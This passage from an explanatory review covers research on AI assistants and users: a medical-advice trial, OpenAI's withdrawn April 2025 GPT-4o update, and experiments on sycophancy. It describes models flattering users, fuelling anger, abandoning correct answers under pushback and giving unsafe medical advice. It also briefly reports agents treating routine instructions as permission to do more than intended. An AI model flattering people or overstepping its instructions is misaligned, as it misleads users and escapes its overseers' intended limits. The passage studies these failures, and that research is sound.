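The people using these models did much worse. In every group using a model, fewer than 34.5% of responses named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% gave the right course of action. The control group, who used a search engine and their own knowledge, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies that they succeeded a little under half the time. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action.

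#### Where the conversations failed

Information was lost in both directions between participants and the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out something the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Wen and colleagues saw researchers leave out details of their questions in much the same way. Patients have a harder task because people without medical training can't know which symptoms matter, a problem doctors deal with by interviewing them.

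Participants then had trouble using what the models told them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Participants picked the right condition only slightly more often than if they had chosen at random from the model's suggestions.

Some of the advice was also bad. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. In another conversation, the model recommended calling part of a US phone number and then the Australian emergency line. Some participants narrowed the conversation by asking closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

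#### Whether cheaper tests predicted the result

Bean and colleagues next checked whether a benchmark would have revealed the problem. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and compared each model's score on them with the results of the people using it. The two were largely unrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

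Simulated patients were not much better as a guide to how real people would do. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, with instructions to use lay language and invent no symptoms. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time. They also varied too little, choosing the right course of action in either all ten attempts or none in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. When they chose correctly 10 percentage points more often in one scenario than in another, real participants did so only about 2 to 3 points more often. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the simulated and real results.

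This is a serious problem for developers, who increasingly test with simulated users because they are cheap. GPT-4o probably described the symptoms more completely than an ordinary person would, and so avoided a problem that made many of the real conversations fail.

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and newer models have since overtaken the ones it tested. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but their higher exam scores are not evidence of that. Participants were paid £2.25 to imagine having symptoms described in a text, and someone with real symptoms might describe them better and try harder. All three models were finished assistants, so the trial can't show which stage of their training caused the problems.

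Results also depend on who is using the model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, versus 32.4% for those without one. Medical students presumably know which findings to mention and can judge the model's suggestions. This is a plausible explanation for the difference between the two trials, but it is untested because they used different cases and comparison groups.

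### An update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

In Bean and colleagues' trial, doctors defined a good outcome in advance. Companies usually have to rely on whether users seem pleased. In April 2025, this led OpenAI to release a version of GPT-4o that it withdrew within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the update, which the company finished releasing on April 25. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 to reduce the harm, and it began restoring the previous version the next day.

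#### What had changed in training

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals that cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to the model's memory of past conversations and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

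A small change in weights can have a large effect. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.2 and the main signal 0.8, the frank answer leads by

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4

If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, the frank answer scores 0.2 lower than the other. Suppose a model starts out giving each answer half the time, with a penalty of β = 0.1 for moving away from that starting point. The best model would give the frank answer 98% of the time under the first set of weights and 12% of the time under the second. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published the real ones, but they show how a signal that is harmless at a small weight can dominate at a larger one.

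#### What the tests showed

The update's benchmark scores generally looked good before OpenAI released it. So did the results of an A/B test, in which the company gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some said this model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI went with the favorable numbers over these impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

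Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users volunteer to try new versions early. Earlier the same week, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

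The A/B test worked as designed. It measured whether users liked the model, and those who tried it apparently did. In Gabriel's terms, the thumbs ratings and the A/B test recorded revealed preferences, but OpenAI had treated them as evidence of something closer to informed preferences or interests. A person who receives warm support for a rash decision has no reason to press thumbs-down until the decision goes wrong, which happens after the conversation has ended.

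It is uncertain how much of this was due to the thumbs signal. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an "early assessment", and no outsider can rerun the training with one change removed. The incident also doesn't show what the average user thought, because the people who complained may not have been those who had liked the model in the test. But an incident can expose a failure that nobody was testing for. Not all such failures involve flattery. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone had meant.

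### What flattery does to people who like it

Experiments can include the controls that the GPT-4o incident lacked. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with an assistant for eight turns. The researchers set up one version of the assistant to endorse the participant's actions and another to disapprove of them.

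People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about 25% higher on being in the right and about 10% lower on willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. But they also rated its answers higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Some described flattering assistants as "objective" or "fair". When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had used the disapproving version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had used the flattering one.

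People therefore gave higher ratings to the assistant that did more to keep the quarrel going. But we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from disapproval making them contrite, because the experiments had no group without an assistant and no neutral version. The researchers had found that people often took "neutral" answers as support.

#### Comparing flattery with an ordinary assistant

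In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was the default, with no special instructions. Another had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, and the other two had instructions to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly. Two hundred people each discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one version. Another 198 each used one for feedback on emails they had written.

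| Version | General knowledge | Truthful after repeated pushback | Discussions that left the user less confident | Improvement in emails (scale of 0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% | 13.9% | +0.34 |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% | 3.6% | +0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 7.0% | +0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 9.7% | +0.24 |

The first two columns come from benchmarks and the last two from the users. All four versions had about the same knowledge, but the strongly sycophantic one abandoned nearly all its correct answers when a simulated user kept objecting.

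Users liked the accuracy-first version least. On five-point scales, they rated it 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version, and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the default. They also trusted it less than the default. The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the default on any of these measures, perhaps because the default was already agreeable. Its answers matched the user's stated view on 72% to 80% of benchmark questions, whereas an impartial model's would average 50%.

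The quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions, so the ratings did not show how much an assistant had helped. However, the emails were short complaints about headphones and noisy neighbors, and a harder task might have revealed a difference.

These results don't show that users preferred false answers. The researchers measured truthfulness on benchmark questions that the users never saw, and the policy questions had no correct answers. The researchers' instructions also changed both the assistant's warmth and its readiness to agree, so users may have objected to how the assistant disagreed rather than to the disagreement itself. A developer could fix the assistant's manner without making the model less accurate.

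#### Choosing flattery, and discounting it

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were not significantly more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A thumbs-up rating doesn't show which of these reasons a user had for giving it.

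Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) provides the strongest evidence against the usual worry about sycophancy. They gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, some talked to an ordinary chatbot, and some to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

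The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Its advice still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82.3% of the 249 experts surveyed expected such advice to push people further apart. In tasks with a correct answer, it also made people slightly more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts and counterarguments that come with it. In support of this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users did.

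Extra flattery weakened the benefit, though even then people ended up no further apart than those who had decided alone. Participants also found the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. This fits Naveed and Fain's finding that added sycophancy earned no better ratings than the default. It suggests that more flattery eventually stops raising approval. It doesn't explain why so many people chose the flattering chatbot in the three-way comparison, but they were choosing a chatbot to talk to rather than an adviser on a set task.

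Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no chatbot, while Cheng and colleagues compared approving responses with disapproving ones, so their seemingly opposite results don't necessarily conflict. Most people also have less pride at stake in an investment exercise than in a quarrel with a friend, and an assistant that hears only one side of a quarrel has few facts with which to correct the user's story. To find out whether ordinary assistants make quarrels worse, researchers would need to repeat the experiment on real conflicts, comparing people who talk to a default assistant with people who talk to none.
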